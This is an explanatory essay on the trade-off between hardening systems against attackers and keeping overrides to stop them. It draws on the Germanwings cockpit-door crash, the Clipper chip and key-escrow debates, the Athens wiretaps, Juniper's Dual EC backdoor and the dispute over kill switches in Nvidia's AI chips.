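# Security Hardening and Emergency Overrides: Can a System Resist Attackers and Still Be Shut Down?

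## What is the conflict between securing a system and keeping the power to stop it?

Engineers harden a system by closing off the ways someone could enter, alter or stop it without permission. Most systems also need an override, a built-in way to bypass the normal rules, so that someone can repair, enter or shut down the system when those rules fail. These aims conflict because a barrier that keeps everyone out also keeps out the repair crew, and an attacker may use any opening left for that crew. The conflict arises in weapons, electricity meters, medical implants, blockchains and AI services, but it is easiest to see in the locked cockpit door of an airliner.

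Until 2001 pilots commonly flew with the cockpit door open, and crew members or even passengers could visit. On 11 September 2001 hijackers seized four airliners in the United States. Congress passed a law in November to fortify the doors, and the airlines had complied by April 2003, according to The Indian Express' *Flydubai flight*. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, now requires large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock and unlock. American and European regulators also required a way in if the pilots are incapacitated. This history comes from the *Final Report* (2016) on the loss of Germanwings flight 9525 by BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau.

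### How the door works

On the Germanwings aircraft, an Airbus A320, electrical catches locked the cockpit door as soon as it closed. The cabin side had a keypad. A switch between the pilots had three positions, UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK, and a spring returned it to NORM.

Someone who wants to enter the cockpit types the routine code on a keypad. A buzzer sounds inside for one second, and the pilots can check the area outside on a camera. If a pilot holds the switch at UNLOCK, the door can be pushed open. If nobody touches the switch, the door stays locked. If a pilot moves it to LOCK, the door stays locked and the keypad is disabled for five minutes. Each further press of LOCK restarts the five minutes.

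The emergency code is for when the pilots may have collapsed. It sounds the buzzer continuously for 15 seconds. If nobody inside reacts in that time, the door unlocks for five seconds and then locks again. A pilot can end the countdown by moving the switch either way, and LOCK overrides any earlier selection. If the locking system loses electrical power, the door unlocks but remains closed.

So the designers took silence to mean that the pilots needed help. They took a press of LOCK to mean that the pilots were in command and the person outside was dangerous, so whoever is inside makes the final decision.

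On 24 March 2015, flight 9525 was cruising at 38,000 feet between Barcelona and Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit at 09:30:24 UTC. Twenty-nine seconds later the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The door buzzer sounded once, at 09:34:31. The cockpit recorder then picked up four calls from the cabin interphone, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and, from 09:39:30, five violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside at 09:41:06, killing everyone on board.

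BEA concludes that the co-pilot kept the door locked. He probably used the LOCK switch, but this is an inference. Investigators recorded the sound of the switch on a flight in a similar A320 but could not positively identify it on the accident recording. The single buzz lasted 980 milliseconds, which fits a routine request; an unanswered emergency code would have buzzed for 15 seconds. There may have been no emergency buzz because LOCK had disabled the keypad, or because the captain never dialled the emergency code. If the co-pilot pressed LOCK just after the single buzz, its effect would have expired about a minute and a half before the impact, so he must have pressed it again.

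Nine years later another crew had the emergency the code was meant for. In February 2024 the captain of Lufthansa flight LH1140, an Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville, went to the toilet, and his co-pilot had a seizure. *Single Pilot Operations?*, from Malta's air accident investigation bureau (BAAI), attributes the seizure to an undiagnosed neurological condition. *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, gives the timings from the Spanish investigation. The seizure began 36 seconds after the captain left. He tried the routine code five times, but nobody inside was fit to answer. He then entered the emergency code, and the co-pilot, who had partly recovered, opened the door before the countdown ended. The captain was back in his seat 157 seconds after his first attempt.

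A pilot moves the same switch in the same way to keep out a hijacker or to lock out his own captain. The lock receives no other information, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. BEA attributes this weakness to the assumption, shared worldwide after 2001, that the threat would come from outside the cockpit, and adds, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

### Two ways to be wrong

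A missed stop happens when nobody can stop a system that should be stopped. In a wrongful stop, an attacker, an accident or a bad decision stops a system that should have kept running. Flight 9525 was a missed stop because the people who would have halted the descent could not reach the controls. The corresponding wrongful stop would be a hijacker getting through the cockpit door and taking the aircraft from pilots who were flying it properly.

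Adjusting a cockpit door's lock controls trades the risk of admitting an attacker against the risk of shutting out the crew. If the designers had left out the LOCK position, the captain of flight 9525 could have entered about 15 seconds after dialling the emergency code, with minutes to spare, but so could a hijacker who had forced the code out of a flight attendant. If they had kept LOCK and extended the countdown to two minutes, pilots under attack would have had longer to notice and refuse, but the captain of LH1140 could have been kept outside for two minutes more.

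The general form is the one that statisticians know from medical tests and alarms. A system receives some evidence that a request to stop it is justified (a code, say, or the absence of a refusal) and obeys when the evidence reaches a threshold *t*. Let *M(t)* be the chance that it ignores a justified request, and *W(t)* the chance that it obeys an unjustified one. Raising *t* can only raise *M* or leave it alone, and can only lower *W* or leave it alone. If a fraction *p* of requests are justified, a missed stop costs *a* and a wrongful stop costs *b*, the expected harm per request is

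*p · a · M(t) + (1 − p) · b · W(t)*

and the best threshold depends on *p*, *a* and *b*, which are facts about the world outside the lock. To bring down *M* and *W* together, the designers have to get better evidence or rearrange the system.

Much of the argument about cockpit doors is over whether attackers or pilots pose the greater threat. BEA considered several new designs, including a fingerprint reader for the crew, a key that a pilot takes when leaving the cockpit, and a reinforced door behind the lavatory so that pilots need not leave the secure area. It recommended none of them because it judged that each would weaken security or add cost for little or no security benefit. It also rated attacks in flight as a greater threat than another crash caused deliberately by a pilot. Business Today's *Flydubai incident raises a question* cites, from The Guardian, the aviation security expert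 Philip Baum, who points out that pilot suicide has killed more people since 2001 than terrorism has. He argues for some way to override the door, perhaps on a timer or under control from the ground.

Baum's count is a good reason to reopen the question, but it doesn't settle it. Hijackers have killed few people since 2001, but cockpit doors have been armoured in that time, and the figure would presumably be higher without the armour. BEA gives no numbers for its own comparison. Getting through the door also doesn't guarantee a rescue. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, one of the earlier cases BEA lists, the captain got back to the controls and pulled up while the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and all 217 people on board died.

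Rearranging the system has had some success. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, so that a flight attendant could open the door if the remaining pilot would not. BEA thought this would make suicide harder without preventing it, and warned that it would put one more person within reach of the controls. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) notes that Lufthansa had such a rule and later changed it. That is why the co-pilot of LH1140 was alone.

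Hindustan Times' *Flydubai cockpit attack* (2026) reports that, according to Israel, the co-pilot of a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv on 30 September 2026 stabbed the captain and tried to crash the aircraft. The motive is unknown. The Indian Express reports that the captain managed to release the door from inside, and that others came in and overpowered the attacker. In these early accounts, the rescue depended on the wounded captain reaching a switch.

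### Overrides, kill switches and backdoors

A kill switch is an override that only stops or disables a system. The cockpit's emergency code does more, since whoever gets in can fly the aircraft. Every override also adds to the system's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can try to get in or give it orders. The cockpit door's attack surface includes the keypad and the flight attendants who know the code.

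Designers also have to decide what a lock does when the power fails. An electric lock on a fire exit usually needs current to stay locked, so a power cut frees the people inside. This design is called fail-safe, meaning that a system that loses power or control goes to the state that protects people. The lock on a storeroom for valuables is usually fail-secure, meaning that it needs current to open and stays locked in a power cut. The A320 door is fail-safe in this respect, so anyone who can cut power to the lock can open it. Cutting the power to a fail-secure lock doesn't help a burglar, but a person who needs to get through in a fire may find it locked.

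"Backdoor" is harder to define. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define it as something deliberately built into a system that gives access to privileged functions or information, and that the system's maker knows about but its user does not. They divide a backdoor into four parts. In a router with a secret maintenance password, the login prompt is the input source, the comparison with the secret password is the trigger, the code that then skips the normal check is the payload, and administrator access is the privileged state.

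Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, instead counts a mechanism as a backdoor only if it subverts the purposes the maker disclosed to the owner, is active without the owner's consent, and is controlled by an undisclosed party. By this test, an ordinary update channel, through which a maker sends new software to devices already in use, is not a backdoor, because the owner knows what it is for and who runs it.

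People use the word "backdoor" more loosely in public debate, to mean any deliberate way around a system's access controls, often but not always hidden from the owner. Zdziarski notes that both sides used it heavily in 2016, when the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help it bypass the security of Apple's own software. This looser sense is more useful for judging the danger of an override, because a thief with the key can do as much through a disclosed mechanism as through a hidden one, though disclosure matters a great deal to the owner's trust.

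### How a device checks an order

The cockpit code is a shared secret, and anyone who learns it can use it. Computers that take remote orders generally rely on public-key signatures instead. Whoever has authority over the device, the key holder, generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one (the private key) secret, and has the other (the public key) built into the device. To send an order, the key holder uses the private key to compute a signature from the order's text. The device then uses the public key to check the signature against the text. If even one character of the order has been changed, the check fails. An attacker who takes the device apart finds only the public key, which can be used to check signatures but, as far as anyone knows, cannot be used to make them with today's computers if the scheme is sound.

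An attacker could still record a genuine order and resend it later, so designers put a serial number or a date in the signed text. They have no similar fix for a stolen key, because a valid signature shows that somebody used the private key on this exact order, but not whether the right person used it or whether the order was wise.

### The power to read, to alter and to stop

How useful a stolen key is to a thief depends on what the override lets its holder do. Some overrides let the holder read data. The best-known is exceptional access, a backdoor that lets authorities read encrypted data under legal process, which governments and security researchers have fought over for decades. An update channel lets the holder replace a device's software. This is the broadest power, because the new software can usually also copy out the device's data or shut it down. A kill switch only lets the holder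 stop the machine. A thief cannot use it to read secrets or put the machine to new uses, but stopping a heart pacemaker or an aircraft engine is dangerous in itself.

The captain of flight 9525 needed only to stop the descent, but to do so he had to get through the cockpit door, which would give him full control of the aircraft. The designers therefore had to make the door secure enough to keep an attacker from gaining that control.

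### When recovery undoes the stop

Resilience, the ability to keep running or to recover after a fault or an attack, also makes a system difficult to stop. During the seizure on LH1140, the co-pilot's leg pressed a rudder pedal with up to 488 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram load. According to Centrum.cz, the aircraft banked five degrees and drifted two degrees off its heading before the autopilot brought it back. In the last two minutes of flight 9525, the recorder registered small movements of the co-pilot's control stick. BEA found that they were too slight to disconnect the autopilot, and the descent continued. On both flights the autopilot held the last setting it had received, and on flight 9525 that setting was fatal.

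Automatic recovery can undo a deliberate shutdown. A watchdog timer is a counter that a healthy program resets every few seconds. If the resets stop, the counter runs out and the hardware restarts the machine, whether the program crashed or an operator deliberately killed it. Data centres use recovery software on the same principle to replace failed programs across thousands of machines. An operator who wants a stop to last must therefore also disable the recovery mechanism or change its record of what should be running. The designers then have to protect the commands that do this, because an attacker would need the same commands to keep the system down.

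## Why do security researchers oppose deliberate backdoors?

Security researchers have made their case against deliberate backdoors mainly in the dispute over exceptional access to encrypted data. The US government began pressing for this access in the early 1990s. In 1997 and again in 2015, a group of well-known cryptographers replied that nobody knew how to provide it on the scale governments wanted without weakening everyone's security.

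Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long secret number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Police who tap an encrypted phone call record only scrambled data. Most proposals for exceptional access therefore rely on key escrow. A third party keeps a copy of the key, or another key that can unlock it, and hands it over when police produce a warrant.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the call. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to build its device around that instead. The government announced the new system, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Matt Blaze, who was a young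 researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). He explains that Americans could legally use encryption of any strength, but companies needed an arms-export licence to sell strong encryption abroad. The government promised to let companies freely export products containing Clipper.

Each Clipper chip contained its own secret number, the unit key. The government kept a copy, divided between two escrow agencies so that neither could use it alone. When two people began a call, their chips set up a session key to encrypt that call only. The caller's chip encrypted the session key with its unit key and put the result in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The block held the 80-bit encrypted session key, the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data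 so that a receiver can detect errors or tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips and sent it ahead of the conversation.

Police who had recorded the call would decrypt the block with the family key, read the serial number and take it to the two agencies. Each agency would supply its share of the unit key. Police could then use the complete unit key to recover the session key, which would decrypt the call.

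This depended on the caller sending a genuine LEAF. To enforce that, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that passed its checks. Without the other chip's unit key, though, it could not tell whether the encrypted session key inside was real. It could test only the checksum, which depended on the session key and other data that both chips shared. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random block has one chance in 65,536 of passing. The NSA had given Blaze a computer card with the same escrow functions, and he used it to try random blocks until the card accepted one. A caller who sent such a block would still get the NSA's strong cipher, but police who opened the block would find nothing they could use.

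The discovery made the front page of the New York Times. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, replied on 2 June 1994. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* points out that Blaze's method did not let anybody read another person's messages. It quotes his draft, which put the search at 28 minutes, far too long to wait for a phone call to connect, though perhaps not for an encrypted e-mail. NIST also said that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would find it easier to buy a different product or to encrypt the message with a second device first.

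Clipper's access failed because users could evade it. They could keep the encryption but bypass the escrow, so a wiretap with a valid warrant would produce nothing. Nobody stole the escrowed keys or listened to a stranger's calls, and NIST was right that the flaw left honest users as safe as before. But its point about easier alternatives did little to help the programme, because NIST was conceding that the access would work mainly against people who had not tried to avoid it.

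Blaze doubts that his paper alone killed Clipper. The chip added expensive hardware to a job that software could do almost for free, and a growing database of users' keys would have tempted eavesdroppers. Only AT&T ever built a full product around the system, an encrypting telephone that cost more than $1,000. By the end of the decade, the government had relaxed the export rules and given up on escrow.

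### The case against key escrow

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and nine colleagues, including Blaze, (1997) asked what any escrow system must contain, not just Clipper. They found two parts that no design could omit: a second route to the readable text that works without the user's knowledge, and a highly sensitive key, or collection of keys, that somebody must guard for a long time. They argued that the resulting problems would remain whether one agency or many held the keys, and whether or not the agencies split them.

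All eleven researchers wrote again, with four new colleagues, after FBI Director James Comey and British Prime Minister David Cameron revived the demand for access to encrypted communications. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) say they object to backdoors on engineering grounds, not to lawful surveillance as such. They expect backdoors to do more damage than they would have in the 1990s because so much more now depends on encryption.

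Much of that damage would come from **complexity**. Even simple encryption systems often turn out to have flaws, and an escrow system must do far more. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues listed the work that a key recovery centre would have to do for a single police request. Its staff would have to confirm that the officer belonged to a real agency, when the United States alone had more than 17,000. They would also have to check the court order, match it to the right user and data, check the dates it covered, recover the key, deliver it only to the people entitled to it, and keep a record. US rules then gave them two hours, day or night, and people in that much of a hurry will sometimes accept a forged request. Officers could identify themselves with digital signatures, but then a thief who stole one officer's signing key could use it to request many other people's keys.

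Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. When a company recovers an employee's lost key, the employee usually knows about it, and the supervisor knows who is asking. Police want to recover keys without the owner's knowledge, so the person with the most reason to notice misuse can't watch for it. According to the 2015 paper, secrecy also makes the access mechanism harder to test.

An argument from complexity can show that flaws are likely, but it can't prove that a particular design has one. The record up to 1997 supports the argument. Researchers had by then found weaknesses in most of the proposed escrow schemes, including Clipper, even though the NSA, which designed it, may have been the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world.

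Escrow also **makes keys a more valuable target by storing them together**. An eavesdropper who wants to read a million people's messages would otherwise have to break into a great many devices. With escrow, he may need only the agent's database or master key, which he could get by bribing or blackmailing an insider. As a rough illustration, if a hundred offices each held a copy of a master key, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues cited thefts from comparable stores of sensitive data. Intruders had taken personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, on which many federal agencies relied, and Chinese agents had broken into Google and read its database of surveillance targets.

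Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline, or split them among several holders so that a thief has to steal from more than one. According to the 1997 report, neither precaution would probably work if access had to be fast. If the parts of a key must be combined within two hours at any time of night, the holders need fast systems that are always available, and the place where the parts are combined becomes a new target. Governments could partly meet this objection by accepting slower access, but the report finds few if any secure systems that operate on such a scale and respond even within a day.

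Key escrow conflicts more directly with **short-lived keys**. Many messaging services use forward secrecy, in which two devices agree on a fresh key for each exchange and delete it after use. Someone who breaks in today can't decrypt last month's messages because the keys no longer exist. An escrow agent has to keep some means of decryption for as long as police may want to look back, so a thief who gets into the escrow can read old messages from that whole period.

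Many services also use authenticated encryption, in which a single key encrypts a message and lets the recipient check that nobody has forged or changed it. Anyone who obtains that key from escrow, with permission or by theft, can write messages in the sender's name as well as read them, even if the escrow system was meant only for reading. Engineers could return to the 1990s practice of using separate keys for encryption and authentication, but that would double the computation and, according to the 2015 paper "Keys Under Doormats," probably introduce new mistakes.

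Finally, **rival governments** would demand the same access if American firms had to admit the FBI. A British developer whose messaging app has users in China might have to give Chinese police a key. Washington and Beijing would agree on few key holders. A separate key for each country would not work well, because people travel with their phones, and visitors' phones are the ones most likely to matter in a terrorism case. Border guards could install a local key, but then travellers everywhere would have to let foreign officials load software onto their phones. Smith and Green (2017), in *A Discussion of Surveillance Backdoors*, add that if even one country stays out of the scheme, well-funded criminals and terrorists can buy their devices there.

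### The Athens wiretaps

Telephone companies already operate a form of exceptional access, because the switches that connect calls often have built-in wiretapping functions. Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs what happened there from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

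Ericsson's design had two parts. Software inside the switch copied a suspect's calls to a police line. A separate management program let staff enter each authorised wiretap and kept a record, so that auditors could compare the running taps with the requests for them. An upgrade in early 2003 put the tapping software into Vodafone's switches even though Vodafone had not bought the program that would have controlled and recorded its use.

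In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed their own software on three of the switches, altering 29 of roughly 1,760 blocks of code. Ericsson had designed the switches to run for decades without stopping, so engineers could patch them while calls were in progress, and the intruders used the same feature. Their software started the dormant tapping function directly and sent copies of calls to a set of prepaid mobile phones. It hid the list of targets in its own area of memory and apparently changed the commands that would have shown the extra programs running.

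The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. After some text messages went undelivered in January 2005, Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and in March Ericsson reported the rogue software.

Investigators established that the intruders used the lawful wiretapping function but had more trouble identifying them. Vodafone removed the software at once, which probably warned the people behind it. The company also lost important log files. A Greek government agency fined Vodafone €76 million.

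In February 2015 Greek authorities issued an international arrest warrant for William Basil, a CIA official who had worked at the US embassy. Statewatch's *GREECE* relays a later report that a prosecutor had proposed trying him for spying. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) attributes the operation to the NSA, saying that the agency installed taps with the Greek government's approval, to protect the Olympics, and secretly turned them back on afterwards. That account rests mainly on an unnamed former US intelligence official, and a former deputy director of the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it. If the official is right, an authorised user rather than an outsider exploited the access, by using it after the authorisation had ended. The 1997 report had warned of this kind of insider abuse.

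Spinellis notes on his blog that Blaze, who co-wrote that report, took the affair as evidence that built-in wiretapping functions become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin, another co-author, agreed but emphasised logging and procedure. An audit might indeed have exposed the taps months earlier, although intruders who could rewrite the switch's own commands might have falsified its records too. Intruders that skilled could perhaps also have written their own wiretapping function, but the built-in one saved them much of the work.

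Besides the Athens case, the 2015 paper cites a broader test. The NSA examined telephone switches built to comply with government wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one that manufacturers had submitted.

### The changed number in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies used these devices as firewalls and to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between distant offices. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two security holes. One was an ordinary backdoor in the program that checks passwords. The other changed a number called Q in the devices' random-number generator, letting an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

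A VPN device makes its encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Juniper used a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and NIST had made a standard. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) explain how it works in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* Dual EC uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying *Q* by a whole number *d* to get *P* is easy, but as far as anyone knows, it is not feasible to find *d* from *P* and *Q* alone. However, whoever chooses the points can choose them so as to know *d*.

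The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it computes the point *sQ* and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its output. It also computes *sP*, and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* becomes the next secret number. Someone who knows *d* can recover the point *sQ* from the output and multiply:

*d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP*

This gives the next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator omits 2 of the coordinate's 32 bytes from its output, so the eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 candidates, the same size as the search that defeated Clipper. Shumow and Ferguson showed in 2007 that this attack was possible. In effect, *Q* and *d* are the public and private keys of an exceptional-access system.

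Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008 with its own *Q*. In 2013 it told customers that they were safe because a second generator processed the output before anyone outside could see it. Checkoway and colleagues found that in the default configuration the second generator never ran, because its loop required a counter to be 31 or below and an earlier step had already set the counter to 32. In the same 2008 release, the random values that a device sends at the start of a VPN connection grew from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to make the calculation work.

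The intruders replaced Juniper's *Q* with one they had chosen, so they did not need to steal anybody's private key. The researchers confirmed that this would work by installing their own *Q* on a real NetScreen device and decrypting a VPN connection. A device that takes signed orders has the same weakness, because guarding the private key is not enough if an attacker can replace the public key stored in the device.

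The calculation is not in dispute, but much of the history around it is still uncertain. Nobody outside knows whether anyone ever held the *d* for Juniper's original *Q*, so it is unclear whether the generator was a working backdoor before the intruders changed it. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* reports that the NSA once told a senator's office about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but now says it can't find the report. The article also reports that Juniper told congressional investigators it had added Dual EC for a customer, which it would not name.

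Juniper blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", according to a Bloomberg report reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* repeats Bloomberg's claim, based on leaked company documents, that the intruders were APT5, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and acted in 2012. That attribution is second-hand and warrants caution.

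Juniper maintains that Dual EC neither caused nor aided the break-in. Matthew Green, who helped analyze the firewalls, told CyberScoop that this was technically true, since the intruders got into Juniper some other way, but that they had apparently then modified the algorithm to spy. Intruders who can rewrite a product's software don't need an existing backdoor, and these intruders also added an ordinary one. But Dual EC gave them a way to read encrypted traffic by changing a few constants, a change that a reviewer looking for suspicious new code could easily miss.

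### Can one side keep the access to itself?

Comey wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear rules, and rejected the word "backdoor". He argued that companies would do better to plan for interception during design than to patch it in later. That is a reasonable engineering principle, and much of the trouble in Athens came from installing half of a planned system. But Abelson and colleagues complained in 2015 that law enforcement had never specified what it wanted in enough detail for engineers to test. They asked officials to publish specific technical requirements before anyone wrote a law.

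Others have hoped to build a weakness that only their own side can use. Smith and Green examine several ways to do this. Designers can hope that nobody else notices the weakness, but outside cryptographers study public standards closely, and they found the one in Dual EC. Designers can also weaken a cipher just enough for an agency with very large computers to break it. That may keep out criminals for a time, but not other powerful states.

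A secret number such as *d* offers much better protection. As far as anyone has shown publicly, Dual EC is secure against people who know *P* and *Q* but not *d*, so in this narrow sense one side can reserve access for itself. In practice, an agency has to share the secret among its staff to use it and still keep every copy safe. If a copy leaks, manufacturers have to change the parameters in every affected device. The intruders at Juniper didn't need the secret.

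A narrower proposal covers only locked phones that police already hold. An officer would read an identifying number from the phone and send it to the manufacturer with a warrant, and the manufacturer would unlock the phone or supply the key. This avoids some of the objections to escrow for live messages. Messages in transit could still use short-lived keys, and a thief who stole the manufacturer's master key would presumably still need to get hold of each phone to unlock it. Many companies already keep recovery keys for their employees' devices.

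The reply from Abelson and colleagues is mostly about scale. A manufacturer would have to recognise genuine requests from thousands of agencies around the world and make sure each agency asked only about phones in its lawful possession. Police could send the phones to the manufacturer instead, which would make false requests harder, but the manufacturer would still have to protect the keys for years. Manufacturers already protect the similarly valuable keys that sign their software updates, so the task is conceivable but still risky. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, relied on signing keys that belonged to legitimate companies.

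How much risk is worth taking depends partly on how much police lose without access, and their early forecasts of that loss were wrong. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40 per cent of their wiretaps. Blaze cites the official count for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He explains that they usually found the readable text on a computer or phone at one end of the conversation.

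But those figures are old, and they cover wiretaps, not seized phones, which became a large part of the dispute later, when manufacturers began encrypting them by default. Investigators also often need an unpatched flaw to get into a suspect's device. Smith and Green list stockpiling such flaws among the strategies that officials have proposed, but while an agency keeps a flaw secret, everyone else who uses the software remains exposed to it.

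## Do the objections to backdoors apply to kill switches?

Some of them do, but two of the main objections to exceptional access are weaker for kill switches. A thief who steals the key to a kill switch can stop machines but can't read anyone's messages, and people notice when a machine stops. However, whoever holds the key may be able to stop many machines with one order, and can profit just by threatening to.

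Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI systems, had to address this question in 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced AI chip that the company sells in China. Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. In a statement that TRT World quotes in English, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as revealing that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

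The following week Nvidia published a longer answer, in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., its chief security officer. He was addressing both Chinese customers who suspected that Nvidia had already built in a kill switch and American politicians who wanted new controls, such as the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act.

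### Nvidia's argument

In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a secure system has several layers of protection, so that an attacker who breaks through one still faces the others. A built-in switch is a single point of failure because whoever controls it can bypass every layer. Because the switch would be part of the hardware, it would also be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so the damage could spread well beyond data centres. Reber adds that customers would stop trusting American technology if they thought it contained such a switch.

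Reber expects readers to object that phones already have a remote wipe. He answers that remote wipe is optional software that the owner controls, whereas a kill switch in a chip would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He meant the comparison to sound absurd, but the security technologist Bruce Schneier had already reported in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* (2008) that the in-car communications service OnStar would soon let the police shut off an engine remotely.

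Most of this argument is against a hidden switch. Reber objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and he says there is no good *secret* backdoor. His objections apply less to a switch that the maker describes in the manual. The Clipper chip is also a weaker example than he suggests. He says its flaws gave malicious parties an opening, but the flaw Blaze found let callers evade the escrow without exposing anyone's calls. The equivalent flaw in a kill switch would let an owner ignore a stop order, but it would not help hackers.

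His point about hardware is stronger, although advocates of such switches want them to be permanent. An owner or a smuggler can delete a switch that exists only in software. Designers could let the chip accept a replacement public key, so that theft of the private key would not compromise the chip forever. They would then have to protect the replacement procedure too, since the intruders at Juniper only had to replace one public number with their own.

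### What a stolen stop key is worth

Suppose a manufacturer openly sells a machine that stops when it receives a signed order. The order can do nothing else, and the manufacturer guards the private key used to sign it. How many of the objections that Abelson and colleagues raised against key escrow still apply?

The key to a kill switch is worth stealing, and a bribed employee could hand it over as easily as an escrow agent could. But it may be easier to guard than escrowed keys, which were hard to keep offline because escrow agents had to respond quickly. The holder of a kill switch might use it once in ten years, or never, and could keep the key in a vault unless the emergency it was meant for required a response within minutes.

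Complexity depends on how many people can give orders. A kill switch with one manufacturer and one kind of order is far simpler than an escrow centre serving thousands of police forces. Schneier was worried about a more ambitious system, described in a Microsoft patent application for "Digital Manners Policies". Devices would obey broadcast orders to go silent in restaurants, switch off on aircraft or stop taking photographs in locker rooms. He argued that this would require an almost flawless hierarchy of authority across devices from many makers. A burglar might use a "no photography" order to blind security cameras, and the police might use one to stop people from filming them. If owners could override an order, somebody would have to decide whether the authorities could overrule the owners.

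Rival governments are at least as much of a problem for kill switches as they were for escrow. If Washington had a switch for chips in Chinese data centres, Beijing would want it removed or would want one of its own. Two governments can each hold a key to the same messages without interfering with each other, but a machine that either government can stop runs only as long as neither objects.

Other objections to backdoors apply less to kill switches. A stop order reveals no stored secrets, so it doesn't conflict with using short-lived keys. Misuse is also harder to hide. The Athens wiretaps went unnoticed for months, but a bus operator soon finds out that its buses won't start. Because nobody needs to conceal a kill switch, its holder can also test it openly and publish a record of every use.

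Still, the operator may at first mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, and if the machine was keeping someone alive, the operator notices too late. The theft of the key can also go unnoticed until the thief uses it.

### Stopping everything at once

A stolen stop key takes less work to misuse than a stolen master key. The thief can send the same short order to every device that accepts it, whereas an eavesdropper with a master key must still collect messages and work through them.

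Suppose a country has 10,000 electric buses, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten buses are idle on a typical day, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose that the buses never break down, but that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief stops all of them for the day. The average is still ten idle buses a day, but it comes from 999 days without trouble and one day without buses. For *N* devices that each stop with probability *q*, the standard deviation of the number stopped is

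*√(N · q · (1 − q))* if they fail separately, and *N · √(q · (1 − q))* if they fail together.

In this example those are about 3 and 316. An operator can afford 25 spare buses but not 10,000.

Electricity grids are more exposed because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Somebody who simultaneously switched off enough of the converters that connect solar panels to the grid could disrupt a country's supply. Guus Pemen, who leads research on electrical energy systems at Eindhoven University of Technology, discusses this risk in *Kill switches*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor. He thinks large-scale coordinated sabotage is unlikely and the Dutch grid is robust, but he sees a serious risk of local power cuts if solar farms shut down in large numbers.

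A kill switch may benefit its holder even if it is never used. A government that can stop another country's buses might win concessions by saying so, for as long as the other country can't remove the switch. Eavesdroppers who reveal their access, by contrast, usually lose it, because their targets change their equipment.

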